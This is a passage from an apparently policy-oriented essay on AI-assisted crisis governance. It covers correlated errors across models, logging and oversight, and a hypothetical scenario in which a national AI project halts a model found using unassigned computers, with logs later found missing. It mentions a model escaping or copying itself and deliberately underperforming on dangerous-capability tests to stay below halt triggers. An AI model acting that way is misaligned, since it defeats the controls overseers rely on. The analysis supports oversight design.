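| All three agree, and they are wrong | 0.1% of unanimous answers | 5.8% of unanimous answers |
| They split, and the majority is wrong | 10% of split answers | 5.3% of split answers |

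Unanimous advice is far more reliable than a split vote when advisers' errors are independent, but slightly less reliable when advisers have the shared cause of error, because a split shows that this cause is not at work. Adding advisers would not solve the problem. Nine who shared this cause would still produce a wrong majority at least 5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for nine independent advisers. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit.

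### How often different models make the same mistakes

AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

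*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families, asked how pairs of sentences were related, together provided about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was wrong 37% of the time when the models disagreed. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent, though Kohli estimated this by treating the human judges as interchangeable.

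The problem also appears outside language puzzles. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that when Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave advice on the same shares, their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

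Even the models in a very large pool can all fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 5.2% of them. This was more than twice the share predicted from the similarity between pairs of models, though it rests on only 17 problems.

Choosing models from different families is a weak safeguard against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used tools that read models' internal activity to see which claims the models treated as true. With one tool, pairs from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second tool, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

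Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that staff can run without knowing the right answer. Staff put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for instance that the escaping model has reached computers abroad and that it has not. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A model can also be consistently wrong, so passing the check does not confirm that its advice is good.

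These tests had known answers, unlike most crisis decisions, and many of the models are now old. They still suggest that officials should use several models mainly to find disagreements worth investigating, not to decide by majority vote. To reduce shared errors, advisers need different evidence as well as different models. For example, an engineer who visits the site may know something that isn't in any of the documents.

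### Reasons, records and equal access

A leader who signs an order should also write down why, in a page or less, including the best objection and what evidence would change the decision. Recording a provisional view before reading the AI's recommendation would help, because comparing it with the final decision would show how far the AI had moved the leader. But some leaders will cling to whatever they wrote first.

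There is little direct evidence that written reasons improve crisis decisions, and a leader can have AI write them in seconds. An oversight committee could partly guard against this by questioning the leader in person and not allowing the leader to use notes.

Records let others check a decision afterwards. Kennedy's tapes did this, but only decades later. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends logging the American government's use of AI, making the logs official records, and having software alert courts or congressional committees to suspicious behaviour by AI systems. The government may hold the only copy of the data, because its contracts often forbid AI companies to keep it. Logging fails if officials move sensitive conversations to private accounts, or if the people entitled to read the logs never read them.

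Overseers also need their own AI to review records that could run to millions of words. Forethought wants legislators and judges to have training, custom tools and technical experts. It notes that parts of the US executive branch can now use new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which could be a large gap in a fast takeoff. But equal access does not make overseers independent, since they could use the same model as the executive and repeat its mistakes.

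### A five-day decision, day by day

Suppose a country runs a single national AI project, and its legislature has approved an emergency plan in advance. After any halt, the head of government must decide within five days whether to resume. Resuming also needs the votes of six of the project's nine board members.

At three on Monday morning, an engineer sees the newest model using computers that nobody assigned to it, which is one of the plan's triggers. She phones the duty officer, who stops the model within ten minutes. She sends a one-page explanation within the hour, and the head of government learns of the halt before breakfast.

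On Tuesday the head of government writes half a page on what she would do if she had to choose that day. Two teams of equal size then receive the same logs. One argues for resuming and the other for a longer halt. They use models from different companies, neither related to the stopped model.

By Wednesday both teams' models have classified the incident as an ordinary mistake in the computers' permissions. Both models used the same logs, so two engineers at the site compare these with separate records from the network equipment. They find that four hours of entries are missing from the logs, which neither model could have detected from the files it had.

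On Thursday a committee of legislators, with its own models and technical staff, questions both teams in private. One member asks the team that wants to resume why it assumes the nearest rival is three weeks behind, when the intelligence estimate ranges from three weeks to five months. The team has no good answer. That evening the teams debate in front of the head of government, who then goes home to sleep.

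On Friday she extends the halt by 30 days while engineers find out what happened to the missing entries. Some advisers want to delete the model, but the plan requires 72 hours' notice for that, and investigators may need it as evidence. She writes down her reasons and what finding would lead her to lift the halt. The committee will receive the full record within a month.

AI might save a day or two by reading the logs and drafting both cases, but people find the decisive fact by checking a separate source. The missing entries could still have an innocent cause, in which case the country has lost 35 days of research. If the model had copied itself elsewhere before Monday, stopping the original would not have been enough.

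### Objections to these arrangements

Leaders may ignore the rules in a real emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less careful rival was pulling ahead. Officials are more likely to follow a procedure that gives them a power they need, as with the 2023 bank guarantee. A national AI project could likewise make it technically impossible to restart a halted model without codes from two people. Some exceptions will be necessary, but each could require a named person's signature, expire after a day and be reported to the overseers automatically.

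Another objection is that triggers are designed for the last crisis. Floods in Bangladesh resemble earlier ones, but the next AI emergency may look nothing like the hacks of 2026. A model could also learn what the triggers are and stay just below them, for example by doing badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. Medical teams have a similar problem with emergency aids. The possible harms listed in *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* include picking the wrong aid and fixating on one explanation. General warning signs, such as missing logs or unexplained network traffic, should stay useful longer than specific ones. Letting any employee call a halt also covers some dangers that nobody listed.

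The hardest objection to answer is that delay favours a less careful rival. One five-day halt would use up about 8% of a two-month lead, which seems worth losing to avoid a serious mistake. Six halts in a year would use up half the lead, and a rival could try to provoke them by faking warning signs. Officials should therefore revise triggers that keep producing false alarms.

If the lead over rivals is only a week, a single halt could use up most of it. The government would have to choose between running a model it does not trust and letting a rival run one. No procedure can make that choice easy, but Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that specialists track rivals' progress and plan for negotiations from the start of the project, so that a deal is still possible when the government has to choose.
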